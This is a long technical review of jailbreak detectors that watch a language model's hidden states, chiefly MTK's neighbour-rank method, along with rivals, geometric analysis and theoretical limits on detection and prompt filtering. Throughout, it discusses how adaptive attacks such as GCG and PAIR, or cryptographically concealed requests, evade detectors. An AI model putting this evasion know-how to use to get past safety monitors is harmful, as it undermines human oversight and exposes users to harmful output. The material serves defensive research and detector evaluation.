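In another test, Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary Dolly prompts, then ran it on pseudo-malicious prompts from OR-Bench. They repeated the test after adding OR-Bench prompts, labelled as benign, to the rival detectors' training data. All the attacks were GCG prompts.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Pseudo-malicious prompts flagged | Attacks caught, with added training | Pseudo-malicious prompts flagged, with added training |
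|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% | n/a | n/a |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 6% | 4% | 81% | 2% |
| Gradient Cuff | 90% | 5% | 12% | 85% | 8% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 5% | 6% | 80% | 4% |
| SaP | 73% | 4% | 3% | 41% | 1% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 4% | 9% | 67% | 8% |
| HSF | 38% | 5% | 32% | 23% | 27% |
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% | 99% | 26% |

MTK flagged fewer pseudo-malicious prompts than ordinary ones, which is surprising because pseudo-malicious prompts should be harder to recognise as harmless. The likely reason is that a quarter of MTK's benign reference prompts also came from OR-Bench, so a pseudo-malicious test prompt can have close benign neighbours from the same collection.

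Zhang and colleagues argue that MTK's success comes from its representation and not just from this data, because adding OR-Bench prompts didn't help the seven rival methods much. False alarms fell for all seven, but six also caught fewer attacks. This is some evidence for their view, but several of the rivals don't have a training set in the usual sense. Gradient Cuff, for instance, uses benign prompts only to choose a threshold, and raising the threshold always reduces both false alarms and detected attacks.

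The more direct control would be to remove the OR-Bench prompts from MTK's bank and measure its false positive rate again, but the paper doesn't report this. It also doesn't report a test on pseudo-malicious prompts from a different text benchmark, such as XSTest. That test would show whether MTK can handle alarming words in general or only in prompts written in the style of OR-Bench.

The test also left out the OR-Bench prompts that the guarded model refused. Zhang and colleagues reason that no detector relying on the model's internals could recognise these as benign, because the model already treats them as harmful. But Latent Guard contradicts this, since it passed most of the harmless prompts that the models had refused. Leaving them out makes the test easier, although a false alarm matters less if the model would have refused the prompt anyway.

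### Overlap between the bank and the test

OR-Bench supplied benign prompts for both the bank and the evaluation, as did Dolly in the pseudo-malicious test. Zhang and colleagues write that the bank and the evaluation prompts come from different datasets, which would rule out leakage. The paper's code, published as *MTK*, also lists OR-Bench and AdvBench among the training data.

AdvBench supplied both some of the malicious reference prompts and the requests that the attacks disguised. The paper describes the malicious half of the reference bank in two conflicting ways. One description divides it equally between three collections. The other lists 600 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, 100 from AdvBench and 100 from MaliciousInstruct. The second is more plausible because MaliciousInstruct contains only 100 prompts, too few for an equal share.

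AdvBench has 520 requests. If the 500 jailbreaks for an attack came from 500 different requests, only 20 requests would be unused, so at least 80 of the 100 AdvBench prompts in the bank would also appear in the test in jailbreak form. The overlap could be smaller if several jailbreaks came from the same request.

The exact duplicates probably don't matter much. If a jailbreak's original request is its nearest neighbour, each of the ten nearest benign prompts moves one place further down the ranking, which raises their average rank by only 1. A shared style could have a larger effect, since AdvBench requests are nearly all short instructions and many of them could be close to the jailbreak at once.

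A test with different reference prompts helps settle this. Zhang and colleagues took all the benign prompts in the bank from one collection and all the malicious ones from another, trying three collections of each. The mean AUROC fell to 0.880. With AdvBench as the malicious source, it was between 0.879 and 0.894. With PKU-SafeRLHF, it ranged from 0.818 to 0.929, depending on the benign source. MTK can therefore detect jailbreaks of AdvBench requests without any AdvBench prompts in its bank.

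The fall from about 0.94 to 0.880 suggests that a varied bank is important. The benign sources in this test were Alpaca, Dolly and UltraChat, so the bank apparently contained no pseudo-malicious prompts. Their absence could explain part of the drop, but the paper doesn't give a separate false positive rate for such prompts.

A larger bank didn't help. The next table gives the AUROC on Llama2-7B, averaged over AutoDAN, DrAttack and GCG.

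| Reference prompts of each kind | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.838 |
| 800 | 0.938 |
| 1,200 | 0.912 |
| 1,600 | 0.906 |

Zhang and colleagues describe performance as stable for banks of 800 prompts or more, but it fell slightly with each increase in size, possibly because ten neighbours cover a smaller region in a larger bank, which makes their average position noisier. The default size of 800 performed best, as did the default distance measure and the default of equal numbers of benign and malicious prompts. If they chose these defaults using the same attacks, the headline results will be slightly too high.

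### Attacks designed to evade MTK

Zhang and colleagues also tested MTK and four rivals against adaptive attacks. They adapted GCG separately to each detector.

On Vicuna-7B, MTK flagged 85% of the attack prompts designed to evade it, while HiddenDetect, SaP, HSF and GradSafe each flagged none of the prompts designed to evade them. On Llama2-7B, MTK flagged 76% and the other four flagged between 0% and 28%.

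The rival detectors are probably easier to evade because their targets are fixed. *HiddenDetect* (2025), for example, builds its refusal vector from 20 words and word fragments, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous". An attacker who knows the vector can search for prompts whose hidden states point away from it at the layers the detector checks. MTK depends on a prompt's position relative to 1,600 other prompts at every layer, so an attacker has more to control.

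HSF has a curved boundary and SaP's boundary has several flat sides, so their failure shows that a more complicated boundary doesn't protect a detector if the attacker can follow its gradient. It isn't evidence against linear rules in particular.

Like the neighbour count in Deep k-Nearest Neighbours, a rank changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the attacker three substitute objectives that should tend to lower the ranks, and ran each with nine different weights on evasion. On Llama2-7B, MTK's true positive rate averaged 0.85 over these 27 runs.

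That average overstates the detector's performance because it includes six runs in which the attack never broke the model and MTK flagged every prompt. A real attacker would abandon those settings. In the runs where the attack succeeded more than 5% of the time, the mean true positive rate was 0.80. The lowest was 0.29, in a run where only 21% of attacks broke the model.

The number of attack prompts may also have been much smaller than the 500 the paper describes. For two of the three objectives, 17 of the 18 published true positive rates match a multiple of 1/21 to two decimal places, such as 16/21 = 0.76 and 20/21 = 0.95. This would be very unlikely unless each rate came from about 21 prompts. With 21 prompts, the rate of 0.76 on Llama2-7B would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.92.

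### How many attacks both succeed and evade detection

Zhang and colleagues estimate the share of attempts that work undetected as ASR × (1 − TPR), where ASR is the attack's success rate. For MTK on Llama2-7B, this is 0.72 × 0.24 = 0.17. The estimate assumes that the detector misses successful and failed attacks equally often. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 0, if every missed attack failed, to 0.24, if every missed attack succeeded.

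The next table applies the same reasoning to all five detectors on Llama2-7B.

| Detector | ASR | TPR | ASR × (1 − TPR) | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.77 to 0.81 |
| SaP | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| GradSafe | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.57 |
| HSF | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.39 to 0.67 |
| MTK | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0 to 0.24 |

MTK's worst case is better than the best case for any of the others, so its advantage in this test doesn't depend on the assumption. On Vicuna, MTK's product is 0.13 and the possible range is 0.03 to 0.15.

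The true figure is probably above the product, because successful attacks should be harder for MTK to detect. The method is based on the idea that a successful jailbreak moves towards harmless prompts, and Lin and colleagues found that successful GCG and AutoDAN prompts moved further than failed ones. In one of the 27 runs, the ASR was 0.38 and the TPR 0.52. The product is 0.18, but the joint rate could be as high as 0.38 if MTK missed every successful attack.

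No assumption would be needed if the paper reported how many prompts both broke the model and got past the detector, which anyone running the experiment could count directly.

### Stronger attacks on neighbour ranks

MTK may have resisted attack partly because the substitute objectives match its ranks poorly. Deep k-Nearest Neighbours also looked robust until Sitawarin and Wagner attacked a smooth approximation of its neighbour count. Zhang and colleagues used average distances or the distance to a single reference prompt, which match a rank much less closely than that approximation matches the neighbour count. They didn't test a smooth approximation of the rank itself.

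They also adapted only GCG. An attack that rewrites whole prompts by trial and error doesn't need gradients, so the jumps in the ranks wouldn't hinder it. An adaptive version of PAIR worked this way against Gradient Cuff.

Attacks on the TED detector are another reason for caution, because they show that ranks aren't inherently hard to manipulate. According to *TED-LaST* (2025), attackers can weaken TED by distorting how inputs are arranged at each layer. *TED++* (2025) found that small deviations can pass a check at each layer even when they add up to an unusual path. These attackers interfere with the model's training, which someone who only writes prompts can't do.

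Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that MTK relies on jailbreaks following different paths from benign prompts. A stronger attack might keep a prompt's hidden states among benign ones at every layer and still get a harmful answer. They also suggest rank may not be the best measure of closeness. They expect some false alarms on sarcasm and role-play, and recommend sending flagged prompts to a human reviewer instead of silently blocking them.

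### Models that accept images

Zhang and colleagues applied MTK to two models that take images as well as text, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. They used a smaller bank with 300 benign and 300 malicious text-image pairs. For the malicious pairs, they generated an image from each AdvBench request.

Across three collections of attacks, MTK's mean AUROC was 0.940 on LLaVA and 0.924 on Qwen-VL. HiddenDetect scored 0.928 and 0.878, and did better than MTK on one collection, MM-SafetyBench, on LLaVA (0.968 against 0.911). MTK flagged 1.4% of pseudo-malicious pairs on LLaVA and 7.3% on Qwen-VL, compared with 11.5% to 44.5% for six other detectors. Again, some of the benign reference pairs came from the same collection as the test pairs.

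One of those six, JailDAM, learns what benign inputs look like and flags anything unusual. Its mean AUROC was 0.627 on LLaVA and 0.593 on Qwen-VL. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li et al., 2025) reports 0.955 for JailDAM on largely the same attack collections. There, the benign training and test inputs both came from MM-Vet v2, a general benchmark of questions about images. Detecting unusual inputs is much easier when the detector has been trained on benign inputs from the same collection as the benign test inputs.

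### K-nearest Contrastive Detection

Hua and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with two simple detectors. They stored only 414 benign examples from MM-Vet v2 and flagged any input that was too far from them. The detector that used the distance to the three nearest examples at a middle layer of LLaVA reached an overall AUROC of 0.964, and the one that used the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.994. The Mahalanobis detector still reached 0.977 with embeddings from FLAVA, a separate model, so it could do well without any information from the guarded model, perhaps just by recognising inputs from MM-Vet v2.

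They concluded that detectors trained only on benign data tend to confuse unfamiliar inputs with malicious ones. Their alternative, K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD), stores examples of both. A small neural network first reduces the last token's hidden state at one middle layer from about 4,000 numbers to 256. Hua and colleagues train this network to group inputs from the same dataset together and to separate benign datasets from malicious ones. After scaling each vector to length one, KCD computes

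score = (distance to the 50th nearest benign example) − (distance to the 50th nearest malicious example)

and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The next table compares it with a detector that uses only the distance to benign examples. The distances are invented, and the thresholds are 0.8 for the benign-only detector and 0 for KCD.

| Input | Distance to benign | Distance to malicious | Benign-only detector | KCD score | KCD decision |
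|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmless | 0.4 | 1.1 | Pass | −0.7 | Pass |
| Unfamiliar harmless | 1.0 | 1.2 | Flag | −0.2 | Pass |
| Jailbreak | 1.0 | 0.7 | Flag | 0.3 | Flag |

The unfamiliar prompt is far from everything, but it is closer to the benign examples than to the malicious ones, so KCD passes it.

MTK makes a similar comparison, because a prompt's ranks depend on where both the benign and the malicious reference prompts are. But its isolation forest learns only from benign sequences. If an unfamiliar harmless prompt had benign and malicious neighbours in random order, its average position would be about 11 at every layer, twice the minimum, and MTK might flag it. Harmless prompts in Zulu would be a good test, because the Zulu prompts in the ten-attack comparison were all attacks, and a detector could have identified many of them by language alone.

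KCD's training has its own risk because it explicitly teaches the network to recognise datasets. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem when choosing the best layer by using pairs of harmless and harmful prompts with nearly the same wording, but they trained the network that processes the hidden states on ordinary datasets. *SALLIE* (2026), a study of another hidden-state detector, included KCD as a baseline and gave both methods the same hidden states and training examples. This makes the comparison fairer than using each method's original data.

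### Other detectors that follow hidden states

Some detectors from 2026 follow hidden states over time without using neighbour ranks. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) monitors the hidden states of the tokens that the model writes in reply. This might reveal an attack that looks harmless when the model finishes reading the prompt, but the model has to start answering before the detector can act. *TrajGuard* summarises malicious hidden states by their mean and covariance, as the Mahalanobis detector does, and doesn't keep a bank of neighbours.

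*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* examines activations across both layers and tokens. In its experiments, a sparse pattern associated with refusal often persisted at earlier positions even when an attack such as GCG had suppressed the refusal signal at the end. This supports the idea that a detector can benefit from more than the final hidden state, although the method uses the hidden states directly, without comparing them with reference prompts.

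MTK's code is public, but no other group appears to have published a replication. Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on four text models, none newer or larger than Llama3-8B, which came out in April 2024.

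## How linear and neighbourhood rules are related, and what limits both

Nearest-neighbour rules combine many linear tests, and they also need a way of measuring distance. They are therefore closer to linear rules than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they present Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) as an alternative to detectors that assume linear separation in a fixed metric space (one with a set way of measuring distance).

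### Comparing two distances is a linear test

Call each stored example in a reference bank an anchor. Take an input with representation h, a benign anchor b and a malicious anchor m. In ordinary Euclidean distance, the input is nearer to b if

‖h − b‖² < ‖h − m‖²

Multiplying out both sides gives

‖h‖² − 2b·h + ‖b‖² < ‖h‖² − 2m·h + ‖m‖²

The term ‖h‖² cancels, which leaves

2(m − b)·h < ‖m‖² − ‖b‖²

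This is a linear test on h. Its boundary is the hyperplane halfway between the two anchors, perpendicular to the line that joins them. A difference-of-means probe applies this test once, with the two class averages as anchors.

A one-neighbour rule passes an input if some benign anchor is nearer to it than every malicious anchor. A bank with 800 anchors of each kind, the size MTK uses, contains 640,000 benign–malicious pairs, and each pair defines a linear test of which anchor is nearer. The inputs that pass all 800 tests for one benign anchor form a polytope, the same kind of flat-sided region that the SaP detector treats as safe. The whole benign region is the union of 800 such polytopes, so it can have dents or separate parts, which a single polytope can't.

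MTK's ranks come from the same tests. Its score at each layer is the average rank of the ten nearest benign anchors. This equals 5.5 plus the average number of malicious anchors that rank ahead of each one. Each malicious anchor counted corresponds to one linear test.

The ‖h‖² term cancels only when a rule compares two distances. If a detector stores only benign examples and flags any input further than r from all of them, the term remains, and the boundary consists of pieces of spheres around those examples.

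### Four anchors where one line fails

Suppose hidden states have two entries, h₁ and h₂. The bank has benign anchors at (0, 0) and (4, 4) and malicious anchors at (4, 0) and (0, 4). No line separates the two classes, because the benign pair and the malicious pair have the same midpoint, (2, 2).

With these anchors, the formula gives four tests. An input is nearer to (0, 0) than to either malicious anchor if h₁ < 2 and h₂ < 2, and nearer to (4, 4) than to either malicious anchor if h₁ > 2 and h₂ > 2. The one-neighbour rule passes the input if it meets either pair of conditions.

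| New input | h₁ < 2 and h₂ < 2 | h₁ > 2 and h₂ > 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5) | Yes | No | Pass |
| (3, 3.5) | No | Yes | Pass |
| (2.5, 1) | No | No | Flag |

The boundary consists of the lines h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 2, which divide the plane into four quarters. A polytope with two parallel sides, which passes any input where h₁ and h₂ differ by at most 2, also sorts all four anchors correctly, but it disagrees with the first rule by passing (2.5, 1). The anchors alone don't determine which rule is right about that input.

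### What a neighbour rule still depends on

Whether one flat boundary is enough depends on the representation. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, discuss two classes that lie on concentric circles. No line in the plane can separate them, but adding a third coordinate, h₁² + h₂², to each point (h₁, h₂) makes them linearly separable. If the radii are 1 and 3, this coordinate is 1 on the inner circle and 9 on the outer one, so a flat boundary at 5 separates the classes. This boundary corresponds to a circle in the original plane.

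Neighbour rules depend on the representation too. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner report that a rule with 75 neighbours classified 94.6% of handwritten digits correctly when it compared pixels, and 98.7% when it compared the activations of a neural network.

The choice of metric can also change the nearest neighbour. If an input is at (1, 3), a benign anchor at (0, 0) and a malicious one at (4, 3), the malicious anchor is nearer, at a distance of 3 against 3.16. Doubling the first entry of every vector moves the input to (2, 3) and the malicious anchor to (8, 3), so the benign anchor is now nearer, at 3.61 against 6. A linear probe trained on the new vectors could halve its weight on the first entry and make the same decisions. Standard neighbour rules don't learn such weights from the labels, so a developer has to choose the scale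 or train a representation that makes distances meaningful.

Zhang and colleagues argue that neighbour relations are more robust than raw distances to changes in a model's coordinate system. This is true of some changes. Neighbour ranks stay the same if all the hidden states at a layer double in length, rotate together or shift together, but they can change if the vectors stretch in only some directions, as in the example above.

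MTK doesn't estimate the shape of the data manifold either. It sorts anchors by the straight-line distance between hidden states, though Zhang and colleagues allow any other metric. On a surface shaped like a horseshoe, points at the two ends can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, and MTK would treat them as neighbours.

Compared with a single linear probe, MTK therefore adds a more flexible boundary and measurements from every layer. Only the more flexible boundary comes from using neighbours, since a linear probe could also use every layer. In Llama-2-7B, the last token's hidden states from all 32 layers have 131,072 entries in total, so by Cover's result a linear probe on them could fit any labelling of a typical training set.

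Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, point out that the pieces of a neighbour rule's boundary are flat in the representation, but the neural network bends them in the space of images. That bending rules out one exact method of attack, but gradient methods still work. They tested three defences that combine neighbours with a neural network, and none appeared more robust than a network trained on adversarial examples.

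### Distances in high dimensions

If the entries of a vector vary independently, high-dimensional points are all nearly the same distance from one another. Suppose each of the d entries follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared distance between an input and an anchor is a sum of d terms, so its mean grows in proportion to d, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √d. The distance itself is typically about √(2d), and its standard deviation stays at about 0.87 as d grows.

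| Dimensions | Typical distance | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.87 | 19% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 0.87 | 6% |
| 4,096 | 90.5 | 0.87 | 1% |

With 1,600 anchors in 4,096 dimensions, the nearest would be about 88 away and the furthest about 93. The anchors can still be ranked by distance, but the ranking depends on small differences.

These differences may have little to do with the labels. Suppose malicious and benign prompts differ only in the mean of one entry, which is 4 for malicious prompts and 0 for benign ones. A threshold of 2 on that entry would classify 98% of prompts correctly. The difference adds an average of 16 to the squared distance between a benign input and a malicious anchor, but chance variation in the other 4,095 entries gives that squared distance a standard deviation of about 157. With 800 anchors of each kind, the nearest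 anchor to a benign input would be benign only about 60% of the time.

A difference-of-means probe built from the same 1,600 prompts would be right about 94% of the time. Averaging 800 prompts of each kind removes most of the irrelevant variation, whereas a single neighbour keeps all of it. Using more neighbours helps a neighbour rule for the same reason, but the extra neighbours are further away, where the labels may follow a different pattern.

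This example is deliberately unfavourable to neighbour rules. The entries of real hidden states are correlated, so the data vary in fewer directions than the number of entries suggests. If only ten dimensions varied, the standard deviation of the squared distance would be about 8, and the same difference of 16 would usually be visible. MTK's mean AUROC of about 0.94 is evidence that the neighbours in its bank carry information about jailbreaks, but it doesn't show how much they would carry about prompts unlike those in the bank.

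### How many examples a neighbour rule needs

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a nearest-neighbour rule can resist small perturbations if the stored examples cover the data well enough. They assume that each class lies on its own manifold and that the manifolds don't touch. Let 2r be the smallest distance between two classes, ε the largest change an attacker can make, and δ the largest distance from any point on a manifold to the nearest stored example of its class.

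After an attack, an input is at most ε + δ from a stored example of its true class and at least 2r − ε from any other class. The rule is therefore right if

δ ≤ 2(r − ε)

With classes 2 apart and attacks of up to 0.5, every point on the manifolds has to lie within 1 of a stored example.

The number of examples this takes grows very quickly with the dimension of the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell needed 450 points to cover two flat squares of side 20 to within a distance of 1, and 1,682 to cover them to within 0.5. The same grid method would need 10¹⁵ points to cover a single ten-dimensional cube of side 20 to within 1. A bank of 1,600 prompts would be extremely sparse in such a space, unless the prompts of interest occupied only a small part of it.

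A sparse bank can still work if labels change slowly across the representation space. But if a representation puts pseudo-malicious prompts close to harmful ones, r is small and the guarantee requires a very dense bank. The guarantee also assumes a known limit on how much an attacker can change the input, which jailbreaks don't have.

### Directions off the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell relate robustness to codimension, the dimension of the whole space minus the dimension of the manifold. A curve has codimension 1 in a plane and 500 in a space of 501 dimensions. A classifier trained on points from the curve learns the right labels there, but the training data barely constrain how it labels points off the curve. Each extra dimension gives an attacker another direction to search for an error.

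In a test of this idea, neural networks trained on two circles became steadily less robust as the circles were placed in spaces of higher dimension, which raised the codimension but left the circles unchanged. A nearest-neighbour rule correctly classified almost all the resulting adversarial examples, but those examples had been designed to fool the networks. On handwritten digits, an attack designed for the neighbour rule did fool it, and some of the altered images began to look like digits of the wrong class.

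They also measured the angle between each perturbation and the directions perpendicular to the circle. In the plane, 88% of perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular, compared with 11% expected by chance. At codimension 500, 93% were, but nearly all random directions would be too, because only one of the 501 dimensions runs along the circle. The high-dimensional result therefore shows that an attack can easily leave the manifold without aiming to, but not that the attack favours perpendicular directions.

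### Adversarial examples on and off the manifold

Attacks can also stay on the manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, compared these attacks with ones that leave the manifold, using images of letters. They made the images by shifting, rotating, scaling and slanting letters from fonts, so they knew exactly which images belonged to the manifold.

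Stutz and colleagues tested ordinary attacks, which change an image's pixels directly. The closest image on the manifold to each attacked image was nearly always the original, so the distance to the manifold was almost equal to the length of the perturbation.

For the second kind of attack, Stutz and colleagues changed the settings that generated a letter, such as its rotation, until the classifier made a mistake. The result was still a proper letter with the same correct label. They call these images on-manifold adversarial examples and regard them as ordinary failures to generalise to new data. These examples were much harder to find than those from the first kind of attack. On real handwritten characters, where a neural network had to approximate the manifold, the attacks made changes such as removing the tail of an "8".

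For example, suppose the manifold is the horizontal axis in a plane, and a clean image lies at (1, 0). One attack moves it to (1, 0.3) and another to (1.6, 0). A detector that flags anything more than 0.1 from the axis catches the first attack but misses the second, even though the second made a larger change. Lowering the threshold can't help, because the second image lies on the axis.

The experiments support the distinction, but they are weaker evidence of how well a detector would work on complex data. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that the studies by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell and by Stutz and colleagues both used synthetic data or small datasets. Images of handwritten characters also have constant background pixels, an artefact that Carlini and Wagner found to be absent from more varied photographs.

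Jailbreaks offer a loose parallel, with optimised suffixes lying off the manifold of ordinary text and fluent role-plays lying on it.

### Why detecting attacked images is nearly as hard as classifying them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that one can turn a detector robust to changes of size ε into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. This limits how much easier it can be to detect an attack than to recover the correct label, even though a detector only has to reject the image. The classifier may be far too slow to run, but it needs no more training data.

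In this theorem, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust on a clean image if it labels that image correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. The new classifier works in two steps:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and use that image's label.

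Suppose a detector is robust when an attacker changes each pixel by up to 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. An attacker then changes each pixel of a clean image by up to 4/255. If the detector rejects the result, the classifier searches all images within 4/255 of that result. The search will find an accepted image, because the clean image is in that range and the detector accepts it. Every image in the range is within 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 of the clean image. The detector never accepts an image that close with a wrong label, so any accepted image the search finds has the correct label.

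Checking every possible image would take far too long, because a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, and allowing nine brightness levels for each gives about 10²⁹³¹ images. Faster search methods can miss an image the detector accepts. Tramèr nevertheless argues that a surprisingly good classifier is suspicious even if it is slow, because progress on robust classifiers seems to depend more on data than on computing power. For example, a claim that a CIFAR-10 detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 implies that a classifier can reach 90% at 4/255, when the best known result was about 79%.

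He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers better than any then known. Three of the 12 are the detectors based on kernel density, local intrinsic dimensionality and Mahalanobis distance:

| Detector | Dataset | Claimed limit ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best known accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Overall length 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
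| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | Overall length 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | At least 81% | 59% |

Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr treats their results as claims about the worst possible attack, a stricter reading than some of the developers may have intended. The comparison gives good reason to try stronger attacks before believing a detector's results, though it doesn't prove that the detector fails.

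Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. One classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255, and a separate detector has 37% for changes of up to 8/255. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust to ε/2 yields a slow detector robust to ε. These results hold for any detector, including those that use a hyperplane or a bank of neighbours.

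### Why the theorem doesn't carry over to jailbreaks

Tramèr's proof adds two distances, so it needs a true metric, in which going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. It also needs a clean starting point and a limit on how far an attacker can move from it. Some measures of text satisfy the first condition, such as the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another.

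No agreed limit on the number of edits defines a jailbreak, because translating a request can change nearly every character. A limit large enough to include such attacks would also include many harmless prompts. Even a small limit can include prompts with different correct labels, since changing "bread" to "bomb" takes only a few edits.

The theorem also compares detection with classification, which aren't separate tasks for a jailbreak filter. An image detector can reject a picture without deciding whether it shows a cat or a dog, but a filter that decides whether a prompt is harmful is already classifying it. Researchers could prove a similar result for a restricted attack, such as one that adds at most 20 tokens, but it would not cover attacks that break the restriction.

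### A computational limit on prompt filters

Prompt filters face a different theoretical limit, which doesn't depend on distance. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no fast external filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their main theorem has four conditions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes a long series of calculations that can't be sped up by using many computers at once. Cryptographers have plausible designs, but their security rests on unproved assumptions.
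- The filter runs much faster than the language model and doesn't have full access to its internals.
- Harmless prompts are very varied, and the filter has to pass nearly all of them. Otherwise it could simply block everything outside a short list.
- The language model is one that Ball and colleagues construct for the proof.

Under these conditions, an attacker can efficiently produce prompts that make the model give harmful answers but that the filter can't distinguish from harmless prompts. This is possible because the filter, unlike the model, doesn't have enough time to uncover the harmful request. More training examples or a more flexible boundary wouldn't solve this problem.

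Two further theorems cover slower filters, including some that run longer than the model. They need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker. In one theorem the model and the attacker share a secret key, and in the other the attacker uses a public key and the model has the matching secret key.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models behave in contrived ways, but argue that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once looked artificial. These precedents are a reason to take the result seriously, but they aren't evidence that current language models have the same weakness. The theorem rules out a guarantee covering every possible model, but doesn't give an error rate for any particular filter.

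The limit applies most directly to detectors that read only the prompt, such as perplexity filters and classifiers on text embeddings. The theorem does not cover a probe or neighbour rule on hidden states, because it uses calculations that the guarded model has already done. If the model has uncovered a concealed request and is about to act on it, its activations must contain some trace of that request. But the trace might not appear at the layer or token that the detector uses, and it need not lie on the hostile side of a hyperplane or near any stored example.
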